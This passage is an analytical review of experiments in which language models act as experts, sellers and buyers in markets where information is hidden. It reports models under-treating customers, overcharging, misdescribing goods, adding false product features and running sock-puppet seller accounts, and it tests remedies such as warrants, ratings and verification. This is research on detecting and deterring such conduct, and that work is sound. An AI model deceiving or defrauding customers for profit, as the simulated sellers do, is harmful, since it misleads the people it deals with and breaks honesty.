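Erlei and Meub then ran markets of 16 rounds, 15 for each combination of market rules and expert's goal. In some, customers could recognise an expert from one round to the next, so an expert who cheated a customer could lose his later business. They compare the results with those of Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, who ran a very similar experiment with people in 2011. The table shows the share of customers with a big problem who got only the small treatment:

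| Rules | People | GPT-5.1, no stated goal | GPT-5.1, own payoff | GPT-5.1, fairness | GPT-5.1, joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 100% | 100% | 2% | 6% |
| Reputation | 64% | 87% | 100% | 5% | 3% |
| Verifiability | 53% | 100% | 97% | 0% | 3% |
| Both | 36% | 99% | 100% | 2% | 13% |

People cheated less under each rule, and half as often when both applied. The rules hardly changed GPT-5.1's behaviour unless the prompt gave it a goal that included the customer. The one clear exception was a fall from 100% to 87% when experts without a stated goal became recognisable.

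Overcharging shows the same contrast. Reputation lowered it from 79% to 62% among people, but among the GPT-5.1 experts without a goal it rose from 62% to 100%. These rates cover only the experts whom customers chose. When every expert's plans are counted, reputation slightly reduced overcharging.

The experts had little reason to change, because cheating rarely lost them customers. When selfish experts were recognisable, customers paid $4.11 on average for a treatment that worked only for small problems. With even odds of a small problem, the treatment was worth $5 on average, so the expected gain from a visit was $0.89, well below the $1.60 customers got for staying away. They still visited an expert 78% of the time, although they could see their own past losses.

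The number of rounds was also fixed and known, so in theory reputation shouldn't have restrained selfish experts even if the customers had been more careful. Reputation did restrain people, who seem not to reason backwards from the last round.

These results fit the view that models follow their payoffs, but they come from one model, and the prompts may have encouraged it to do so. Even the experts given no goal were told to find a strategy for the game and told that they had no legal obligation to solve anyone's problem. A model told neither might treat its customers better.

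### Why verifying the treatment did so little

Erlei and Meub report that verifiability often made the market worse. Among experts with no goal and no reputation, for example, total income fell from $14.60 a round to $8.04. Much of this fall may be due to chance, because when every expert under-treats, total income depends heavily on which problems customers have. A customer with a small problem adds $10 − $2 = $8, while one with a big problem subtracts $2.

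The reported incomes imply that only about 37% of treated customers had big problems in the first of those markets, compared with 60% in the second. The last two columns below show what total income would have been with equal numbers of big and small problems, leaving the rates of fraud and participation as they were:

| Experts | Reported, not verifiable | Reported, verifiable | Equal problems, not verifiable | Equal problems, verifiable |
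|---|---|---|---|---|
| No goal, no reputation | $14.6 | $8.0 | $10.7 | $11.9 |
| No goal, reputation | $20.2 | $15.2 | $12.7 | $12.0 |
| Own payoff, no reputation | $15.2 | $9.9 | $10.1 | $11.7 |
| Own payoff, reputation | $9.8 | $12.6 | $10.8 | $12.0 |

After this correction, verifiability helps slightly in three of the four comparisons and hurts slightly in one. All eight totals are close to the $12 that theory predicts for a market where everyone under-treats. The correction also removes most of reputation's large, contradictory effects on income. The fraud rates are therefore better evidence than the incomes, and they show that verifiability changed very little.

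Prices help explain why. With verifiability and no reputation, the experts without a goal who attracted customers charged an average of $2.73 for the small treatment and $5.49 for the big one. At those prices, they earned 73 cents on the small treatment but would have lost 51 cents on the big one. Customers had favored the cheapest experts, which drove prices so low that treating a big problem honestly meant taking a loss.

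People's prices also favoured under-treatment, but less strongly. They charged $4.06 for the small treatment and $6.41 for the big one, making $2.06 and 41 cents respectively, so they earned less by giving customers the big treatment when they needed it, but still made a profit. Nearly half of their customers with big problems got the right treatment.

### Changing the seller's goal

The goal in the prompt made far more difference than the rules. Under-treatment nearly disappeared when the expert's prompt included either the sentence "You only care about fairness between yourself and Player B" (the customer) or an instruction to maximise the two players' total payoff.

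Neither prompt produced an ideal expert. The fairness prompt led experts to over-treat 25% to 39% of customers with small problems, which wasted $4 each time. The joint-payoff prompt led them to charge so little that they lost about $1 a round on average when customers couldn't verify the treatment. Verifiability was more useful with this prompt, because experts then posted higher prices for the big treatment and made a small profit while remaining mostly honest.

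A prompt that tells a model to care about the customer can make it honest, but in a real market the seller's owner writes the prompt and would need a reason to choose a considerate goal. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, found one possible reason in an experiment where human experts could hand their decisions to a model and choose its goal. Human customers were more likely to approach an expert when they could see the model's goal. Letting customers check the seller's instructions beforehand may work even where they can't judge the service afterwards.

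### When a bad rating costs no sales

With ordinary goods, the buyer usually learns after the sale whether the product matched the description. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, published in May 2026, simulates such a market with ten sellers and ten buyers, all played by GPT-4o, over ten rounds. The market sets the prices, so a seller can gain an advantage only through what it makes and what it claims. Each seller can spend $18 a round on production:

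| Product | Seller's profit per item | Buyer's gain per item | Most a seller can earn in a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| High quality, sold as high | $4 | $4 | $16 |
| Low quality, sold as low | $1 | $1 | $9 |
| Low quality, sold as high | $6 | −$4 | $54 |

Buyers gave each purchase a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and later buyers saw the totals. But the ratings didn't affect sales, because buyers had plenty of money and bought every item on offer. A seller who cared only about profit should therefore have lied about everything from the first round.

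The sellers lied much less than that. On average, 46 of the 357 items sold in a run, or 13%, were low-quality goods sold as high-quality ones. Each seller earned about $12 a round, less than it could have earned by selling honestly, even though its prompt told it to maximise its profit.

This is evidence that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, does not closely follow its payoffs. It is weaker evidence of honesty, because the sellers also passed up profits they could have made honestly. They sold 95 low-quality items, truthfully described, at $1 each, when high-quality goods would have earned them more. Some sellers may have miscalculated, or acted on the prompt's statement that a higher rating might attract more buyers.

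In a second version, a seller could back a claim with a warrant, a sum of money it loses if the claim proves false. A buyer who paid for high quality and got low quality could pay $1 to challenge the warrant and receive the seller's $8. A lie earns the seller $6 if no one challenges it and loses $2 if the buyer does. If buyers challenge a share p of such lies, a lie earns 6 − 8p dollars on average, which is less than the $4 an honest seller earns once p is above 1/4.

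Warrants seemed to work well. The number of falsely described items fell from 46 to 14 per run, sales of genuine high-quality goods rose from 216 to 365, and buyers' total gains rose from $776 to $1,485. *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI* (Mehta, Nichols and colleagues, 2025) had already found that such stakes limited deception by model sellers, in an experiment with 250 human participants and about 5,000 rounds of sales.

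The penalty itself may not have caused the improvement in the GPT-4o market. Warrants were optional, and items without one sold just as reliably, so a seller could still make $6 from a lie by leaving the warrant off. The 14 false items earned a reported total of $84, or exactly $6 each, as they would have if no seller had lost its stake.

Unless those totals leave out the stakes, the sellers became more honest in a market where nobody paid the penalty. They may have offered warrants to attract buyers and then told the truth to protect their stakes. Reading about penalties for false advertising may also have made them more careful in general. An experimenter could separate these explanations by describing the warrants to sellers who can't use them.

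The same researchers tested whether financial pressure would make sellers lie again by posting messages about higher fees, a price war or an urgent loan payment in a channel the sellers could read. With ratings alone, there were 7 to 10 false items per run, compared with 46 in the market without these messages. With warrants, there were none with higher fees, 1 with the loan payment and 8 with the price war. The paper is inconsistent about whether sellers could talk to each other in the original market, so the lower numbers could be due to communication between sellers rather than the pressure.

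Ratings also do less to keep a seller honest on its last sale, when it has no future business to protect. The researchers repeatedly asked the sellers to imagine that the market was about to close, and every seller said it would switch to low-quality goods. The question was hypothetical and let them choose only between switching and staying honest, so the answers may overstate what they would do. But human sellers do something similar. Cabral and Hortaçsu, whom the paper cites, found that negative feedback on eBay sellers rose by 44% before they left the site. A stake avoids this problem because the seller loses it in the same round as the lie.

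### When the seller can shed its record

A bad record does little harm to a seller who can start again under a new name. In the earlier example of repeated play, a seller caught lying lost future trust worth $2,700, more than enough to deter a lie that would earn $1,000 if buyers were sure to discover it.

Now suppose a new seller gets 80% as much trust as an established one. The liar can change her name and lose only a fifth of that amount, $540, so even certain discovery no longer deters her. Buyers could make new names less valuable by trusting newcomers less, but this would also hurt honest newcomers.

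The GPT-4o sellers in the previous market could reset their ratings, and the ten of them did so about 11 times per run. They gained nothing by it, since bad ratings hadn't reduced their sales. New identities play a larger role in the used-car market of *Agent Bazaar* (May 2026), where one deceptive seller controls up to nine of the twelve seller accounts. It offers only poor cars, worth $5,000 each to a buyer, and describes them as better cars, using a different writing style for each account.

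After a purchase, the buyer votes up, votes down or abstains, depending on how well the description matched the car. An account's rating is the share of its last ten votes that were positive. When a false account's rating falls below 0.3, the deceptive seller closes it and opens a new one with a rating of 0.8.

When the deceptive seller ran three false accounts out of twelve, they received less than 5% of revenue, whether the buyers were Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. When nine of the twelve were false, they still received only 10% to 17%. Honest sellers kept nearly perfect ratings, while the false accounts averaged 0.4 to 0.5, so the ratings remained informative despite the fresh starts.

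Buyers bid less often when there were more false accounts, making about six bids a round with nine of them and ten with three. Some of that fall is sensible caution, because few honestly described cars were left in the market. But honest sellers lose business when buyers are wary of them too.

The experimenters varied the number of false accounts but not whether the deceptive seller could replace them, so the results don't show how much it gained by discarding its record. They also designed this seller to lie, so its behaviour can't show whether visible ratings would make a model more honest if it could choose whether to lie.

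The researchers also tried to make buyers harder to deceive. When there were six false accounts, instructing Gemini buyers to compare each price with the claimed quality and to consider the seller's rating cut the false accounts' revenue share by about 30%. The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, by rewarding it for detecting false listings and buying well. Its detection rate rose from 88% to 92%, while the number of false accounts it faced in training rose from three to about seven. Better buyers reduce what a seller can earn by lying, but the researchers did not test whether sellers in this market respond by lying less.

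### When complaints are sometimes wrong

The buyers discussed so far knew what they had received. A real platform often sees only complaints, some of which are unfounded, and many misled customers never complain. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates this with model sellers that write listings for products from real catalogues. A seller sees some of a product's true features and can add others, such as "fully waterproof". Under competitive pressure, 63% to 80% of the features that the four models added were false, even when they were told to be honest.

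Mistaken complaints make it hard to set a penalty. Suppose that 5% of an honest seller's customers complain by mistake. Each round, her rating rises by a quarter of its distance from a perfect 1 and falls by the complaint rate. It settles at 0.8, where the gain of ¼ × 0.2 equals the loss of 0.05. If the platform doubles the penalty to deter liars, her rating settles at 0.6. In the simulation, honest sellers lost 9% of their sales under a strong penalty of this kind.

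Yang and colleagues ignore complaint rates up to about 7.5% and penalise highly rated sellers more heavily for anything above that, on the assumption that customers question a trusted seller less. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule. However, if 30% of misled customers and 5% of other customers complain, a seller can mislead one customer in ten without penalty, because 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 5% = 7.5%.

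A careful liar could exploit this, but the models that the researchers told to try lied far too much and lost their ratings. The threshold fails completely only when misled customers complain barely more often than satisfied ones.

More surprisingly, after complaints lowered their ratings and sales, sellers still made about as many false claims as those whose ratings never fell. The inequality for repeated games assumes that a sender connects her lost business with her lies, but these models apparently didn't make that connection or didn't act on it.

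The models lied less when the researchers added a short note each time a seller's rating fell. The note reminded the seller to watch its rating and sales and to reconsider anything it had done that might have reduced them, but did not mention honesty. When the note stayed for the rest of the run, false claims fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the researchers removed the note as soon as the rating recovered, much of this improvement disappeared.

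Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interested honesty. A neutral note at the same moments had no effect, so the interruption alone can't explain the change. But only sellers whose ratings fell saw the real note, and some of them may have dropped their latest claims because it asked them to reconsider. Giving the same note to sellers who had lost no sales would show how much of the effect came from the lost sales.

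Explaining in every round that false claims lower ratings and sales was much less effective, and about half of the added features were still false. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may connect a fall in sales with their own claims without a reminder.

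## Whether model receivers make good use of a check

A check deters a seller from lying only if a buyer runs it, reads the result correctly and acts on it. When the buyer is also a language model, it can fail at any of these steps.

### What five models paid for their checks

Mahmud and colleagues had each of their five models play both sender and receiver in MixTalk, the game in which tools can check half of the facts. The receiver's payoff is roughly the accuracy of its estimates minus a penalty for the checks it makes. In the table, false suspicion is the "paranoia" score for rejecting true claims. Each cell gives the result for the 12-fact game first, then the 24-fact game.

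| Receiver | Accuracy | Cost of checks | False suspicion | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.83 → 0.77 | 0.28 → 0.20 | 0.22 → 0.22 | 0.56 → 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.84 → 0.77 | 0.33 → 0.20 | 0.11 → 0.13 | 0.52 → 0.57 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 0.86 → 0.77 | 0.38 → 0.27 | 0.12 → 0.14 | 0.48 → 0.50 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.83 → 0.76 | 0.46 → 0.35 | 0.19 → 0.17 | 0.36 → 0.40 |
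| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.83 → 0.75 | 1.03 → 0.74 | 0.05 → 0.07 | −0.20 → 0.02 |

The five models were almost equally accurate, so nearly all the difference in their payoffs comes from how much they spent on checks. In the smaller game, GPT-4.1-mini spent 1.03 on checks and GPT-5-mini spent 0.28, with the same accuracy. GPT-4.1-mini would almost certainly have earned more by guessing without any checks.

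GPT-4.1-mini also had the least false suspicion, perhaps because its many checks confirmed claims that other receivers doubted. GPT-5-mini checked little and rejected the most true claims. Mahmud and colleagues also report a "skepticism" score, which covers all rejected claims, true or false. Dividing one score by the other suggests that about 39% of what GPT-5-mini rejected in the smaller game was true, compared with 12% for GPT-4.1-mini. (An estimate that differs from the claim by a single point counts as a rejection.)

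Mahmud and colleagues conclude that good senders tend to be poor receivers. This fits the four reasoning models, but not GPT-4.1-mini, which did badly in both roles. Among the reasoning models, Kimi did well as a sender and badly as a receiver, and Gemini did the reverse. But Kimi's estimates were as accurate as GPT-5-mini's, so it wasn't noticeably easier to mislead. It just paid more for its checks. The results are therefore weak evidence that models good at persuading others are bad at resisting persuasion.

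To reduce Grok's overspending, Mahmud and colleagues found, for each episode, the receiver that had earned the most against the same sender. They then told Grok how often these receivers had checked each claimed fact and how much they had spent on average, and suggested a spending limit of 1.25 times that average.

They measured the result partly by regret, the gap between a receiver's payoff and the best payoff any receiver achieved in the same episode. They used the sender against which the average gap was largest. In the larger game, Grok's regret fell by 23.6% and its payoff rose by 6.5%. In the smaller game, the changes were only 5.1% and 0.8%.

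The gain came from spending less on checks. In the larger game, Grok's checking costs fell by 18.7%, or about 0.05, but its payoff rose by only about 0.03. So it seems to have lost about a third of the saving through less accurate estimates, although Mahmud and colleagues say its judgment did not get worse.

Grok also read the senders' original messages, which came from the same tournament as the statistics, so the test can't show whether senders would lie more if they expected fewer checks. A receiver who checks less saves money and still benefits from the honesty that other receivers' checks encourage, but if every receiver checked less, senders would have less reason to be honest.

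### Reading the result of a check

In *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, Nik Khah (2026) gave models a check that needed no judgment about cost. Each round, a player chooses between two buttons, one worth a point and the other worth nothing, and a reporter announces the result. The reports are accurate for the first four rounds. After that, the buttons may swap, the reporter may start reversing every result, or both may happen.

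If the reports suddenly flip, the player can't tell from them whether the buttons changed or the reporter started lying. Nik Khah therefore added one verified record. It might show that the button pressed in round 5 paid 0 and that the reporter had said 0. In that case the reporter is honest, because under the rules a reporter who starts lying lies in every later round. The model had to answer with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning.

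| Model | Lying reporters caught | Honest reporters cleared, buttons unchanged | Honest reporters cleared, buttons swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 93–94% | 84% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 62% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.6% | 74% | 52% |

Qwen 72B caught every liar, but it also accused 38% of the honest reporters when nothing had changed and the record matched the report. When the prompt stated the answer outright, the model got all of those cases right, so it could read the question.

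The two larger models' results for swapped buttons are less secure. Even with the answer in the prompt, Qwen 72B got 11% of those cases wrong and Llama 26%. Llama's result for unchanged buttons also fails a strict reading of a rule Nik Khah set in advance. When the prompt said that the reporter had not started lying, Llama still called it a liar 4% of the time, and this rose to 29% when Nik Khah added a record that matched the report.

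Nik Khah presented the same facts as a plain log, meeting minutes, a story and a sports commentary. With the buttons unchanged, Qwen 72B caught every liar in all four formats, but it cleared 81% of honest reporters in the commentary and only 38% in the minutes. Qwen 32B cleared every honest reporter in the story but caught only about three-quarters of the liars. In the minutes it caught every liar but cleared only 69% of honest reporters with the buttons unchanged and 41% with them swapped. The wording seems to have changed how readily Qwen 32B accused reporters, rather than how accurately it read the record.

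Other details unrelated to honesty also affected the models' answers. The Qwen models cleared fewer honest reporters when the record covered round 6 instead of round 5. Llama's answers depended more on which letter stood for "honest".

The models also often failed to act on a correct verdict. In a separate prompt, Nik Khah asked which of two new buttons paid, with only the reporter's claims as evidence. If the reporter is lying, the player should choose the button it reported as losing. When they had correctly identified a liar, the Qwen models made this choice only 12% to 20% of the time, and Llama 37% to 44%. The models answered the two questions separately, so the prompt for the choice didn't include their verdict.

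These results come from one randomly generated set of 64 games and three models from 2024. A model that can reason before answering might clear many more honest reporters. But all four reasoning models in MixTalk showed more false suspicion than GPT-4.1-mini, which is some reason not to assume this, though the tasks are very different.

### What false accusations cost

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that 100 sellers say their cars are sound, and 80 of them are telling the truth. A check catches 95% of the liars but also wrongly accuses 30% of the honest sellers. The probability that an accused seller is lying is

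(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.30) = 0.19 / 0.43 ≈ 0.44

Of the 43 sellers the check flags as liars, 19 are lying and 24 are honest, so only about 44% of the accusations are right. Of the 57 it clears, 56 are honest, so a buyer can rely on a clearance much more than on an accusation. The share of correct accusations would rise only to 45% if the check caught every liar, but to 83% if it wrongly accused 5% of honest sellers instead of 30%.

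The buyer should still refuse the accused sellers' cars. With the payoffs from the original car game, a sound car earns him $3,000 and a faulty one costs him $5,000, so buying an accused seller's car would lose him about $530 on average. Compared with buying all 100 cars, refusing the 43 makes buyers $23,000 better off but sellers $86,000 worse off, and $48,000 of the sellers' loss falls on honest ones. A check can therefore help the buyers who use it while leaving the market as a whole worse off.

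False accusations also weaken deterrence. If every accused seller pays a penalty F, a liar expects to pay 0.95F and an honest seller 0.30F. Honesty is worthwhile only if the gain from lying, G, satisfies

G ≤ (0.95 − 0.30) × F

The penalty has to be at least $1,538 to deter a lie worth $1,000, compared with $1,053 if honest sellers were never wrongly accused. With a $1,538 penalty, an honest seller loses $462 on average from false accusations.

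### Whether models doubt an interested sender

A receiver who can't check a claim can still consider why the sender is making it. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested whether models do this. They described people who recommended financial, property or medical options, and varied how close each person was to the listener and what that person gained from the recommendation.

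They compared the models' opinions with the predictions of a formula. It assumes that the adviser chooses her words to increase

λ × (the listener's reward) + (1 − λ) × (her own reward)

where λ runs from 0 for a selfish adviser to 1 for a selfless one. The researchers took λ and the adviser's reward from each model's own ratings, so the test is whether the model's trust in a recommendation follows from its view of the adviser. For GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, the correlation with the formula was between 0.79 and 0.91. For three reasoning models, including o1, it was between 0.33 and 0.72.

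Wu and colleagues then gave three of the models transcripts of 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. The correlation was now at most 0.19. Asking the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised it to 0.31 at best. The models did better on shorter transcripts, so irrelevant detail may have distracted them.

The drop may also have a simpler explanation, because all of the channels were promoting a sponsor. Their incentives therefore probably varied less than those in the invented cases, and less variation tends to lower a correlation. A low correlation shows only that the models' opinions of the products had little to do with their ratings of the channels, not that the models believed the advertisements.

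In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) measured how bad advice affects a model's choices. Six newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, had to find a safe download among real websites, pick the best offer among listings that included a scam, or choose a code change that fixed a security hole. GPT-5 acted as an adviser and was given the right answer, along with secret instructions either to help or to mislead. The six models were told only that the suggestions came from an outside adviser.

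Misleading advice cut the average success rate by 40.6 percentage points, and helpful advice raised it by 19.9. Yet when asked to rate the advised action from −1 to 1, the models gave misleading advice an average of −0.47 and helpful advice 0.54. So the models could often recognize bad advice when asked to rate it, but still followed it without that prompt.

Robinson and colleagues tried two remedies. One was a sentence warning that the advice could be manipulative. The other was a program that asked the model to value the advised action and to choose an action of its own, each time without showing it the adviser's words. The program then decided which action to take. The reported averages imply these success rates:

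| | Misleading adviser | Helpful adviser |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 31% | 91% |
| Warning | 49% | 76% |
| Program | 67% | 74% |
| No adviser | 71% | 71% |

With the program, the models did about as well as they would have without an adviser. The program's formula helps explain why. The trust score starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.5 + v²/4 if the model gives the first piece of advice a positive value v. The program follows the advice over the model's own choice only if the score exceeds the model's usual success rate. With a success rate of 0.7, v has to be above 0.89, but the average for helpful advice is 0.54. In the two tasks with only one decision, the program therefore mostly ignores the adviser, as a receiver does in a babbling equilibrium.

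Whether protection is worthwhile depends on how many advisers are misleading. The models do best with no protection when fewer than about 32% of advisers are misleading, and with no adviser when more than about 39% are. Only between those figures do they do best with the program, and then by less than one percentage point. These averages cover only 24 tasks, but they show that a receiver can lose as much by rejecting good advice as it gains by rejecting bad advice.

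In the bargaining experiment by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, trusting the other side's words did not lead to a worse price. The judge scored the less informed side's credulity on a scale where 2 meant weighing claims critically and 3 meant tending to trust them, and the averages ran from 2.25 to 2.69. The less informed side still got about 58% to 70% of the gains from trade, the opposite of what theory predicts. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the better-informed side gave in to the other's ambitious offers, so its misleading statements had little effect on the price.

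Some buyers failed to use facts they already had. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to sell for profit. In one version, the average price exceeded the most that the goods were worth to the buyer, an untrained copy of the same model, even though the buyer's prompt stated that limit. Customers in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* made a similar mistake by looking mostly at prices and ignoring the experts' incentives to cheat.

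### Comparing answers when nobody knows the truth

Several models can judge a claim independently even when nobody can check it against the facts. In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) have one model answer questions and three small models mark each answer right or wrong. They reward each of the three judges according to how its verdicts relate to those of the others.

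Simply rewarding agreement would encourage the judges to call everything right. Chen and colleagues avoid this by splitting the answers into two groups and counting four kinds of outcome for each pair of judges, A and B. The score for a group is

(both say right × both say wrong) − (only A says right × only B says right)

The payment is the product of the two groups' scores. Suppose each group has four answers, two of them right, and B judges them all correctly. If A also judges them all correctly, each group scores 2 × 2 − 0 = 4, and the payment is 16. If A calls every answer right, the two judges never both say "wrong" and B never says "right" alone, so each group scores 0 and the payment is 0.

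If A reverses every verdict, each group scores 0 − 2 × 2 = −4, and the payment is again 16. The reward is therefore the same for a truthful judge and one who always says the opposite. The information score in the advice game has a similar limitation. Chen and colleagues' proof that truth-telling is the best strategy allows for this exception.

In the experiment, the rewards gradually changed how likely each judge was to give each verdict, without retraining the models. The judges' majority vote was right 87.0% of the time on hard school science questions, compared with 78.0% for the best alternative method. On MMLU, a test that covers many subjects, the figures were 70.7% and 60.0%. On graduate-level science questions, the majority vote was right 22.5% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options.

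Much of the improvement came from the two weaker judges catching up with the strongest. On the hard school questions, one weaker judge's score rose from 57% to 86%. The strongest judge had scored 83% alone, only about four points below the final vote.

The proof also assumes that the judges' mistakes are independent given the truth. Models trained on similar text may share misconceptions, and the reward would then favour agreeing on the same mistake. In this experiment, one judge was a Qwen model, another was a DeepSeek version of Qwen, and the model answering the questions was the same as one of the judges.

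None of the judges gained anything from a particular answer being accepted. A seller who earns $2,000 from a sale might give up the reward for agreeing with the others. The method also needs at least two judges who know something about the fact, so it can't help a buyer when only the seller has seen the car.
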